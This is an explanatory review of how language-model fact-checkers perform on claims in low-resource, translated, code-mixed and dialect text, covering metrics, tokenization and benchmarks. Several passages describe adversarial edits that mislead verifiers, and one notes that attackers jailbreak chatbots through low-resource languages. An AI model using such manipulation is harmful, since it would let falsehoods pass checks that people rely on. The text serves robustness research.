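# How well language models check claims in low-resource, translated and mixed languages

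## How a language model checks a claim, and how a claim's language can vary

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. Organisations such as Snopes and Full Fact check claims by hand, but far more claims circulate than they can check. Since the 2010s, researchers have built systems that do parts of this work, and many people now ask a chatbot about claims they doubt. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 markets in which 10% of adults use an AI chatbot for news every week. Most current fact-checking systems, and all such chatbots, use a language model, which is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next.

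A verifier is a model that reads a claim, with or without evidence, and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Researchers have built and tested most verifiers in English. In practice, a claim may be in Nepali, translated from another language, or written in a mix of Hindi and English, and researchers disagree about how reliable verifiers remain on such claims.

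### From claim to verdict

"Hot water with lemon cures dengue fever" is an invented example of the kind of claim that spreads through messaging apps. A person or program first has to decide that the claim is worth checking. A system then has to find relevant pages, pick out the sentences that matter, and give a verdict. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) set out these last three steps for a collection of 185,445 English claims, which annotators wrote by taking sentences from Wikipedia and altering many of them.

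The system can search for an existing fact-check or for fresh evidence. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that looks for an existing fact-check first, because false claims tend to come back in new wording. That new wording can make the fact-check hard to find. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rambling German post about an "occupier statute" and low election turnout. The matching fact-check addresses the claim that Germany is an occupied country, and the two texts have almost no words in common. If nobody has checked the lemon claim before, the system searches an encyclopedia or the web. The original FEVER system ranked Wikipedia pages by the words they shared with the claim and gave rare words such as "dengue" more weight. This method needs the claim and the page to be in the same language.

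A page on dengue is mostly about mosquitoes and symptoms, so the second step selects the few sentences on treatment. Some claims need more than one passage. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a system needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

The verifier then compares the claim with the passages. If the selected sentence states that no remedy cures dengue and that care consists of rest and fluids, the verdict is "refuted". The difference between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" can be subtle. Thorne and colleagues told annotators that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. Some later collections add a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

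A single language model can now do every step of a fact-check. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), it splits a complex claim into parts, finds and summarises evidence for them, and writes a justification with its verdict. A mistake in the search then carries through to the verdict, and the final score alone won't show which step went wrong.

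### Two kinds of verifier and two sources for a verdict

To make a fine-tuned verifier, developers train a language model on labelled claims, which adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, built one from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They added a layer that outputs one of three labels and trained the model on the FEVER dataset, giving it each claim with its evidence. They compared it with general models that received only a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and a definition of each label. A few-shot prompt also contains solved examples, two for each label in their experiment. Neither method changes the model's weights. Chain-of-thought prompting, a further variant, asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

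A change of language can affect fine-tuned verifiers and prompted models differently. A fine-tuned verifier can learn patterns in the wording of English claims that may have no counterpart in Nepali. Reliance on wording is a concern even without translation. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained some verifiers on claims without evidence to test how far the wording alone reveals the label. A prompted model has no such narrow training to mislead it, but it depends on whatever Nepali was in its general training data. Its prompt can also mix languages in ways that are easy to overlook, such as combining a Nepali claim with instructions, solved examples and an article in English.

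Verdicts also differ in whether the model relies on memory, meaning what it retained from training, or on evidence it is given. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested the same models both ways, once with the claim alone and once with the evidence beside it. Ahmad and colleagues test only memory. The model must answer TRUE or FALSE in a single word, and they score the claim by subtracting the model's internal score for FALSE from its score for TRUE. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tests reading. Each claim comes with the article that professional fact-checkers wrote about it, after another model has removed the sentences that reveal the conclusion. A wrong verdict from memory may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the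 fact but cannot produce it in the claim's language. Missing knowledge is a much less likely explanation when the model has been given the right passage.

### Five language conditions

Studies of "multilingual" fact-checking cover at least five different situations. The table shows the lemon claim in each, using Nepali. Nepali is a low-resource language, meaning there is little text and few labelled examples to train on. It shares the Devanagari script with Hindi.

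| Condition | What the verifier receives | English gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Native claim in a low-resource language | तातो पानीमा कागती हालेर खायो भने डेंगु निको हुन्छ। | If you take hot water with lemon in it, dengue gets better. |
| Claim that a benchmark's makers translated | तातो कागती पानी पिउनाले डेंगु निको हुन्छ। | Drinking hot lemon water cures dengue. |
| Claim that the checking system translated | If you eat hot water with lemon, dengue gets better. | Already in English: a clumsy rendering of the native claim |
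| Code-mixed post | Hot water मा lemon हालेर खायो भने dengue निको हुन्छ। | As for the native claim, with "hot water", "lemon" and "dengue" in English |
| Romanised text | tato panima kagati halera khayo bhane dengue niko hunchha | As for the native claim |

A native claim is one that somebody first made in the language of the test. It reflects how speakers of that language talk (colloquial Nepali, for example, uses the verb for eating with water too) and the subjects, names and rumours they talk about. Shah's tests use 190 native claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian, so the German claims are not translations of the English ones.

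Benchmark makers can compare languages more closely by translating claims. Ahmad and colleagues use 1,500 parallel claims, which state the same facts in each of eight languages. The claims come from an earlier collection, whose makers translated English sentence patterns and filled in names from Wikidata, a public database. The sentences are somewhat artificial because they follow English originals and cover subjects chosen for an English test.

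Translation by the checking system runs in the opposite direction. The system translates a claim from a language such as Greek or Nepali into English, and the verifier receives only the English version. Shah uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate the Greek and Romanian claims this way. Here translation is a proposed remedy, but the translator's mistakes become part of the claim being checked. The word "translated" in a paper's summary can refer to either procedure, so it is worth checking which one the paper used.

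Code-mixing, or code-switching, is the use of two or more languages in one sentence or post. The example in the table keeps Nepali grammar and takes its nouns from English. Romanisation changes only the script, so romanised Nepali is Nepali written in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling. The two often occur together, as in "hot water ma lemon halera khayo vane dengue niko hunxa", but they are separate problems. Software that restores the Devanagari script would help with romanised Nepali but would not remove the code-mixing.

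### Why the language could matter at all

A model's training data may include the fact that dengue has no cure thousands of times in English but only a handful of times in Nepali. A correct verdict in Nepali then depends on knowledge carrying over between languages. Labelled claims are even scarcer than training text. FEVER's annotators were all native speakers of American English and worked from English Wikipedia. The 2026 edition of CheckThat!, a yearly fact-checking contest, covers Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish, and Struß and colleagues list low-resource languages as future work.

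A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a set vocabulary. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that developers derive this vocabulary from a sample of training text and then keep it fixed. Common English words therefore usually get their own token, while words from languages rare in the sample are split into pieces. The same meaning can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

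*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) traces the excessive splitting of words in Devanagari, the script used for Nepali, to a rule inherited from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The rule cuts text into unbroken runs of letters before the tokenizer (the program that does the splitting) learns its vocabulary. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, does not class Devanagari vowel signs as letters. The rule therefore cuts the Nepali word तातो ("hot"), which has two consonant letters each followed by a vowel sign, into four pieces that later steps cannot rejoin. A tokenizer for English and Nepali stayed near 4.4 tokens per word even after the share of Nepali text was increased twice. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, keeps vowel signs inside the word, so the problem varies from model to model.

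Many tokens per word could hurt a verifier's performance. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so at five tokens per word it can read only a fifth as much text as at one, which leaves less room for evidence. It also has to assemble a word's meaning from fragments found in many unrelated words. *The Token Tax* (2025) treats the token count as a possible source of weaker performance. Its effect is hard to isolate, though, because a language with a high count usually has little training text as well. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) summarises earlier work that uses tokens per word as a stand-in for a language's share of the training data.

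Writers of romanised Nepali also spell the same verb in different ways, such as "hunchha", "huncha" or "hunxa", and each spelling breaks into different tokens. Mamta and Cocarascu add phonetic misspellings to English claims as a stress test, but in romanised Nepali such variation is normal.

Finally, the evidence may not exist in the claim's language. Peng and colleagues' test pool has 145,287 fact-checked claims in English and 583 in Thai. In the part of their test where a post and its fact-check may be in different languages, all 2,337 pairs with a Hindi post have an English fact-check, partly because of how the pairs were assembled. A system checking such a post has to search across languages and then compare a Hindi claim with an English passage. If the search finds nothing, the system can reasonably answer "not enough evidence", even though the same claim could have been refuted had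 it been made in English.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. When most claims in a test have the same label, a verifier can score well by always giving that label, without distinguishing true claims from false ones. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) warns that the standard measures can mislead in this way. The imbalance can differ by language. In Shah's collection, "refuted" is the correct label for 181 of the 190 English claims and 109 of the 190 German ones, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right 95% of the time in English and 57% in German.

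Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each label separately and then averaging, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The F1 of a label combines precision (how many of the verdicts with that label are right) and recall (how many of the claims that deserve the label receive it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The verifier above has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for "false", so its F1 for that label is 0.89. Its F1 for "true" is 0, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44.

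AUROC is calculated from the scores behind the verdicts. It is the chance that a model scores a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the same verifier calls a claim true when its score is above zero. It gives the two true claims −1 and −2, one false claim −1.5, and the other seven −3 or lower. Every verdict is "false", but the true claim has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.94. The verifier separates true claims from false ones quite well, but its threshold is too high, which accuracy alone would not show.

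Resistance to manipulation needs its own measure. A perturbation is an edit to a claim or its evidence that tests whether the verdict changes when it should not. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the edit must leave the correct label intact. Misspelling "dengue" meets this requirement, but inserting "does not" before "cure" doesn't. The attack success rate is the share of claims judged correctly before the edit that the verifier judges wrongly after it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the rate this way for classifiers in general.

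Imagine two verifiers that do equally well on 100 English claims and then face the same claims in Nepali:

| | Right before the edit | Of those, still right after it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verifiers, English | 90 | 72 | 20% |
| Verifier A, Nepali | 60 | 48 | 20% |
| Verifier B, Nepali | 88 | 44 | 50% |

Verifier A is much worse in Nepali and no easier to fool there. Verifier B looks nearly as good as in English until somebody tampers with the claims. A fall in accuracy and a fall in attack resistance are different quantities, and either can occur without the other. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the attack success rate for this reason, since accuracy under attack also reflects how good the model was to begin with. (The extra loss under attack, the loss an edit causes in another language minus the loss it causes in English, is a further comparison again.)

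Published rates need careful reading because those of Mamta and Cocarascu mostly match the relative fall in accuracy, which subtracts the verdicts an edit corrects from those it makes wrong. If an edit makes 20 of 90 correct verdicts wrong and corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, the strict rate is 22% (20/90) and the net rate is 17% (15/90).

### Three views of the gap

The language gap is a verifier's score in English minus its score in another language. Some argue that weaknesses developers have fixed in English reappear in other languages, so a verifier that passes English tests may still be easy to mislead in Nepali. Others argue that the gap comes from weak models, or from models nobody has adapted to the language, and should shrink as models improve. A more practical view is that translating claims into English first solves most of the problem.

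Lower scores may come from the language itself, or native claims may simply be harder to check. If the language is the cause, a model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but fail to express it, which should be easier to fix. The search for evidence may also fail before the verifier receives anything, in which case a better verifier would help little. Another open question is whether mixing languages within a sentence makes checking less accurate in itself. The crucial test of the view that old weaknesses reappear is whether manipulation works better outside English. If weak models are the cause, as another view holds, the key question is whether current chatbots still check claims less well outside English.

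## The view that a change of language reopens weaknesses fixed in English

In the late 2010s, researchers found that small changes in wording could mislead English-language verifiers. Many newer models resist those changes. On one view, this resistance comes from English data (misspelled posts, reworded claims and fact-checks) and does not extend far beyond English.

Weaknesses in particular languages matter most for deliberate manipulation, because someone spreading a falsehood can pick the language in which the verifier is weakest, even if its average performance over many languages is good. *BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent in chatbot safety, where developers do most safety training in English and a few other widely used languages, and attackers get harmful text out of chatbots by writing in low-resource ones.

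### How early verifiers failed in English

Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, attacked six systems for checking FEVER claims, including the four best entries in the first FEVER contest. They noticed that FEVER's annotators had repeatedly used a few phrasings, such as "was born in" and "directed by", and wrote 65 rules that replace these with less familiar ones. One rule turns "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". Both sentences are false because D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it.

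The rules turned 2,708 claims into 29,495 new ones, and the accuracy of all six systems fell by 11 to 29 percentage points. Athene's fell the most, from 68% to 39%. These figures overstate the effect of rewording alone, because 42 of the 65 rules negate the claim and so reverse the correct verdict. Rules that kept the meaning lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 points. Athene did worst on these too, mostly because it answered "supported" regardless of the claim.

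When Thorne and Vlachos gave two of the models the correct evidence, accuracy still fell from about 87% to about 67%, so the search for evidence was not the main problem. A tenth of the new claims they inspected were ungrammatical or made no sense, which explains some of the drop but far from all of it. The models had learned how FEVER's annotators wrote, and they did much worse when the writing changed.

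### What newer models have and have not repaired

The fullest comparison of older and newer models covers the search for existing fact-checks that match a claim. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A system can then find the fact-checks whose lists are closest to the claim's. A second, slower model, the reranker, reads the top 50 and improves their order.

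They edited English claims in six ways that fact-checkers see on social media:

- **Capitals:** restoring normal capitalisation, or putting the whole claim in upper case.
- **Typos:** misspellings, abbreviations and slang, in a light and a heavy version.
- **Negation:** one or two negations. "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" becomes "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu".
- **Names:** replacing one or all of the names, for instance "Harvard" with "Oxford".
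- **Rewriting:** a light or heavy paraphrase by a language model.
- **Dialect:** African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish (from Singapore) or Jamaican Patois.

GPT-4o wrote five candidates for each edit. GPT-4o was then given a second prompt to remove any that the original fact-check no longer addressed or that no social media user would plausibly write. Human reviewers found that this filter let through no bad edits but rejected almost half of the good ones, so the remaining edits may be milder than what people post.

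The score is mean average precision. When a claim has one matching fact-check, the system earns 1 for ranking it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and nothing if it falls outside the top 20. The average over all claims is then multiplied by 100. The table shows how many points two models gained or lost before reranking. The models are all-distilroberta-v1, which is older and smaller, and NV-Embed-v2, which its developers built from the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B. One test collection pairs tweets with fact-checks of about 19 words, and the other pairs them with full articles of nearly 700 words.

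| Edit | Older model, short fact-checks | Newer model, short fact-checks | Older model, full articles | Newer model, full articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All upper case | −35.4 | −0.6 | −23.9 | −1.1 |
| Heavy typos | −13.9 | 0.0 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| All names replaced | −5.4 | −0.3 | −11.1 | −13.0 |
| Jamaican Patois | −11.4 | −0.2 | −8.7 | −3.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −6.6 | −0.9 | −12.8 | −3.4 |

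On short fact-checks, NV-Embed-v2 and another model built from Mistral-7B lose less than 3 points under every edit, while the older sentence-t5-large loses 27 points to negation. But on full articles, both newer models lose 9 to 13 points when every name changes, and the reranker recovers little of that. On short fact-checks, the reranker increases the newer models' loss from negation to 6 to 8 points.

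These tests concern search, and some of the edits would not test verdicts fairly. A fact-check comparing Covid-19 with flu is relevant to both versions of the negated claim above, but the two versions may deserve opposite verdicts.

The English results are less encouraging for verdicts. In their survey of attacks, Liu and colleagues summarise the results of Mamta and Cocarascu, who applied 17 kinds of edit to English claims. Typos, phonetic misspellings and added tautologies did the most damage to both the fine-tuned BERT verifier and the prompted models. Of the prompted models, Llama 3 was the easiest to mislead, and Gemma 7B was the most robust without chain-of-thought prompting. All were open models from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Still, "fixed in English" is too strong as a general description. It is accurate for capital letters, and mostly accurate for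 typos and dialect when the task is to find a short fact-check.

### Why the repairs might not carry over

Magomere and colleagues also tried three fixes for a weaker embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2. The first, fine-tuning it on pairs of claims and fact-checks, improved its scores on both clean and edited claims. The second trained it to give an edited claim nearly the same embedding as the original, using 70,954 pairs of claims produced with GPT-4o's help. This raised its score on Nigerian Pidgin from 65 to 80. The third left the model unchanged and had GPT-4o rewrite each incoming claim in a standard form before the search. This raised the score on claims with typos from 68 to 78, slightly above the model's original score of 76 on clean claims.

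All of these repairs used English material. Repeating them in Nepali would require Nepali claims with matching fact-checks, a language model that can produce believable Nepali misspellings, or one that can turn colloquial Nepali into standard Nepali without changing the claim. All three are harder to find than their English equivalents, which is the best argument for the view. The view can be right even if models don't treat Nepali in any special way, as long as developers made the repairs in English and skipped them in other languages.

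"Reopens" is slightly misleading, because some of the weaknesses would be new. Upper case was a problem for all-distilroberta-v1 because its tokenizer treats "apple" and "Apple" as different words, while models that ignore case were unaffected. This weakness cannot recur in Nepali written in Devanagari, which has no capital letters. But English training gives a model little practice with the variable spelling of romanised Nepali.

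The dialect results are evidence against this view. Jamaican Patois differs a good deal from standard English, yet NV-Embed-v2 lost only 0.2 points on it with short fact-checks. Magomere and colleagues suspect that newer models do better because they are larger and their training data contains more social media text. If so, the resistance comes from training on varied writing, and it could extend to other languages without a separate fix for each. The extent would depend on how much of each language is in the training data. Patois is a much easier case than Nepali because it shares most of its vocabulary with English.

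### Accuracy and refusals in 30 languages

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five prompted models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, ranging from 23,215 claims in English to 118 in Khmer. The claims come from professional fact-checks published between 2007 and 2024. The models received no evidence, and the instructions were in English. A model had to answer "true" or "false", or "no verdict" if it could not decide.

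GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but returned "no verdict" for 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure must leave those claims out, because a model that leaves 43% unanswered can be right about 57% of the total at most. If the same holds for the other models, multiplying accuracy by the share of claims answered gives the share of all claims that each model judged correctly:

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on answered claims | Correct, as a share of all claims |
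|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

GPT-4o falls from first place to third, behind its predecessor and a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Neither ranking is the correct one, because "no verdict" is better than a wrong verdict for someone who would believe the wrong one, but useless to someone who needs an answer.

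Refusals distort comparisons between languages in the same way. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 English claims and gets 72 right, then answers 40 of 100 Nepali claims and gets 32 right. Its accuracy on the claims it answers is 80% in both languages, but the Nepali speaker receives fewer than half as many correct verdicts. A model that refuses the hardest Nepali claims could look better in Nepali than in English. The opposite can happen if a model refuses hard claims in English but guesses in Nepali. Saju and colleagues found that refusal rates vary across languages as well as between models, so differences in accuracy alone are a poor guide to how useful a model is in each language.

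With that caution, GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rates differed widely between languages. It was wrong about 49.9% of the time in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. Error rates do not simply fall as the amount of available training text rises, since there is far more text in Arabic than in Dutch. Some of the spread must come from the claims, which differ in subject, difficulty and the proportion that are true. Saju and colleagues used a regression to control for several such differences, including a claim's age and whether it was phrased as fact or opinion. The odds of a correct verdict were still 0.43 times those in English for Arabic and 0.58 times for Polish.

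Another of their results helps explain why a change of language might matter. GPT-4o did better on claims made after its training data ended (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%), although it should have known less about them. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5 Turbo (79.8% against 66.1%). A different mix of true and false claims in the two periods could explain this, but Saju and colleagues suggest that the models rely partly on tone, formality and general plausibility. All five models were also more accurate on claims that sounded like opinions than on claims that sounded like facts. If a model judges claims by how English falsehoods tend to sound, its method may not work in Serbian. Thorne and Vlachos exposed a similar failure in 2019, in models with far less knowledge.

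### Low-resource languages and English dialects

*BLUFF*, by Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, covers many more low-resource languages. Its dataset has about 201,000 items in 78 languages, 58 of them low-resource. A detector reads a news article or social media post and labels it real or fake, which is a little different from checking a claim against evidence. Detectors trained on the task in English averaged a macro-F1 of 81.9 in high-resource languages and 72.0 in low-resource ones.

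That gap of 9.9 points fits the view, but it shrinks to 3.7 when the detectors train on all the languages together. The paper's headline figure of 25.3 points comes from a single older model on a harder task with eight labels. Script also made a large difference, with detectors trained on Latin-script languages averaging 77 on Cyrillic-script languages and 47 on Arabic-script ones. But distance from the training script cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on Arabic-script languages stayed between 30 and 47 whatever script the training languages used.

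Prompted models showed no consistent gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.4 in high-resource languages and 61.4 in low-resource ones when the prompt was in English, while Mistral-7B scored 56.9 and 49.7. None of the seven models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters, scored above 66 in either group, and a model that is barely better than guessing in English has little room to do worse in other languages.

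English dialects allow a cleaner comparison, because the same text can be written in standard English and in dialect. A companion study, *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), used grammatical rules to convert real and false content from standard American English into 50 dialects. One rule changes "We need to do this" to "We are needing to do this". Of the ten detectors trained only on standard English, nine lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points of macro-F1 on human-written texts. The tenth gained 11 points, probably because its earlier training on tweets suited it poorly to standard news text. There was almost no loss on AI-generated texts.

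Prompted models lost up to 27 points, but those results are hard to interpret. The models gave no usable verdict on 58% to 98% of the texts. The best of them, Mistral-7B, has a reported macro-F1 of 78.3 on dialect and a reported miss rate of 99.3% on false content. These two figures cannot describe the same set of verdicts, because a model that misses nearly all false content cannot have a macro-F1 much above 50.

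Across all the experiments by Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, dialect hurt honest speakers more often than it helped liars. It led detectors to label real content as fake in 27,020 cases and to accept fake content as real in 4,169. With human-written text, however, detectors trained only on standard English leaned slightly the other way, missing more fakes in 33 of the 50 dialects.

The dialect texts are artificial. The researchers expect real dialect to cause larger losses, because it also differs in vocabulary and style. Real dialect could also cause smaller losses, since the rules used to generate the texts sometimes produce forms that few people would write, such as "Our democracys are", and a detector may fail because of these odd forms rather than the dialect. No collection of false content originally written by people in these dialects exists to test which is true.

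### From lower accuracy to lower resistance

If the view is right, the same edit should lower a model's score more in other languages than in English. Heavy typos do not lower NV-Embed-v2's score on short English fact-checks. If equally heavy typos lowered its score by ten points in Nepali, that would be strong evidence for the view. The view would be wrong about typos if they had no effect in Nepali either, even if the model did badly on clean Nepali claims. If the view is right, training on misspelled Nepali claims should also help in Nepali much more than further training on misspelled English ones.

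None of the results above directly tests this view. Magomere and colleagues edited claims only in English, and Saju and colleagues compared languages without editing the claims. *BLUFF* contains fake articles made with 36 manipulation tactics, but Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues leave the analysis of detection by tactic to future work. *DIA-HARM* comes closest, because its edit is the change of dialect. Experiments that corrupt the evidence in several languages test the view more directly than any accuracy score does.

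A verifier with low accuracy in a language may still resist attacks well. If it gets few Nepali claims right, those may be only the easy ones, and its verdicts on easy claims can be hard to change. Results can also depend on how researchers count refusals. If a typo turns a correct "refuted" into "no verdict", one researcher may count this as a successful attack while another drops the claim from the total, so the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

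It is also hard to make edits of equal strength in two languages. Deleting the last letter of "dengue" leaves the word recognisable, but deleting the last vowel sign of पानी, the Nepali word for water, leaves पान, which means betel leaf. A verifier that changes its verdict after the second edit may have judged the new claim correctly.

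## The view that the gap comes from weak or unadapted models

A claim about malaria is no harder to check in Twi, a language of Ghana, than in English for someone who speaks both. On this view, a verifier scores lower in Twi because it was trained on too little Twi or has not been adapted to the task. Developers can fix both problems with a larger model, a few solved examples in the prompt or some training on labelled claims.

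If this view is right, weak models should also do badly in English, and strong or adapted models should have only a small gap. Adaptation should also help other languages at least as much as English, since otherwise the gap would grow.

### The same health claims in eleven languages

*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best material for testing these predictions. Its dataset has 18,256 claims in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu.

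About half of the dataset consists of parallel claims about health. The team chose 93 English articles from the World Health Organization's website. Human translations into five of the African languages already existed, and the team commissioned translations into the other five. GPT-4.1 generated questions about each article to guide the annotators. The annotators wrote English claims that the article supports, refutes or does neither, and marked the sentences that support or refute each claim. Native speakers then translated the 848 claims.

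The other half covers culture and news. For each language, annotators used Wikipedia and news articles in that language to write roughly 810 claims on local subjects such as food, sport and political leaders. These are closer to native claims, but they differ between languages, so a lower score in one language may only mean that its claims are harder.

The verifier reads a claim with the whole article and answers "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". In a second condition, it also receives the marked sentences. Azime and colleagues call the first condition "without evidence", even though it includes the article. The three labels are about equally common, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. For open models, whose weights anyone can download, the team took the label the model gave the highest probability, so these models could not lose points by refusing to answer.

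### Three examples, and where they help

Given the marked sentences but no solved examples, five of the ten open models averaged between 33% and 37% on the health claims in African languages and scored between 33% and 36% in English. One of them, AfriqueQwen-14B, scored 33.24% in English and in five of the African languages, so its failure was not specific to African languages. A model would get the same score by giving every claim the same label.

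Azime and colleagues then added three solved examples to the prompt, one for each label. The table shows accuracy on the health claims before and after.

| Model | English | African average | Gap with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 33.2% → 92.3% | 33.7% → 77.3% | 15.0 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 34.7% → 73.6% | 35.3% → 47.5% | 26.1 |
| Command R | 63.8% → 89.8% | 39.3% → 46.5% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2% → 84.1% | 78.6% → 77.9% | 6.2 |

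The most striking result in favour of the view is the rise from 34% to 77% by AfriqueQwen-14B, a Qwen model trained further on African-language text. Qwen-3-14B, which is the same size but lacks that training, gained only 12 points in the African languages. But the solved examples helped all three open models more in English than in the African languages. Cohere's Command R gained 26 points in English and 7 in the African languages, so its gap grew from 24 points to 43. The examples seem to show a model what the task is, which only helps if the model can already read the language.

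Extra training text in a language does not always help either. AfriqueGemma-12B, which also had further training on African languages, scored 38% with three examples, while the ordinary Gemma 3 12B scored 52%. AfriqueQwen-14B's gains were uneven. With examples, it scored 71% to 87% in eight of the African languages, but 58% in Twi and 55% in Wolof, the two with the least text on the web.

### A little training

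Azime and colleagues also fine-tuned AfriqueQwen-14B on 2,328 claims, a little over 200 per language. They tried LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small number of added ones, and QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights in fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit version of QLoRA worked best. On health claims with the marked sentences, it raised accuracy from 33% to 65.2% in English and from 34% to an average of 60.0% in the African languages.

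A 5-point gap appeared once the model could do the task. Most of it came from Twi (45.2%) and Wolof (46.9%). The other eight languages averaged 63.5%, less than two points below English, and Swahili scored slightly higher than English.

The trained model was worse in every language than the untrained one with three examples in its prompt, so this result supports the view less than it seems to. Other training methods were even less reliable. The model reached only 36% in English with 4-bit QLoRA, and it stayed at 33% after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The team did not search for better training settings. The gap might well be larger in a verifier that had learned the task properly, as it was when the same model received three examples.

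### The gap grows before it shrinks

On these health claims, the gap first widens as models get larger, whereas in some other tests larger models have a smaller gap. The table compares GPT-5.2 with four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which ranges from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Each model was given the article, but no marked sentences or examples.

| Model | English | African average | Gap |
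|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37.0% | 34.2% | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.3% | 30.4% | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.6% | 39.8% | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5% | 60.7% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 82.5% | 5.7 |

The smallest model performs close to chance in every language, so its gap between English and the other languages is small. As the Gemma models get larger, they improve in English well before they improve in the African languages, which widens the gap. GPT-5.2, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken, does fairly well in all the languages, and its gap is narrower than the 27B model's. Whether progress seems to widen or narrow the gap therefore depends on which models are compared.

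The comparison is rough, because GPT-5.2 comes from a different developer and was tested with one prompt, while the Gemma scores are averages over three. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation between prompts of about 10 points in Amharic, Hausa, Shona, Swahili and Zulu. Adding the marked sentences lowered its Amharic score from 72% to 40%. It can evidently read Amharic well enough to score 72%, so something about the longer prompt must have caused the drop. Some of the apparent language gap in open models may come from difficulty handling certain prompts.

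### GPT-5.2 by language

The next table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy in each language, again with only the article, and the amount of text in that language in MADLAD, a large collection of web pages.

| Language | Web text (MB) | Health, parallel claims | Culture and news, different claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| Amharic | 509 | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| Shona | 266 | 85.1% | 74.3% |
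| Swahili | 2,400 | 84.8% | 71.2% |
| Igbo | 251 | 83.7% | 84.9% |
| Hausa | 630 | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Oromo | 88 | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| Yoruba | 239 | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| Zulu | 257 | 80.7% | 69.2% |
| Twi | 25 | 79.2% | 91.5% |
| Wolof | 5 | 77.4% | 70.6% |

On the parallel claims, the gap ranges from about 1 point in Amharic to 11 in Wolof. Each score is based on roughly 700 claims, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, but the gap in Wolof is too large to be. Twi and Wolof come last here as well. The gap is much smaller with a strong model, but some of it remains in the languages with the least text.

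In the culture and news scores, by contrast, Twi comes second only to English, and Swahili, which has by far the most web text of the ten, is third from last. A shortage of Swahili training text can hardly explain this, because GPT-5.2 scored 85% on Swahili health claims. More likely, the claims or their labels differ in difficulty between languages.

### X-Fact and the small model that beat the large ones

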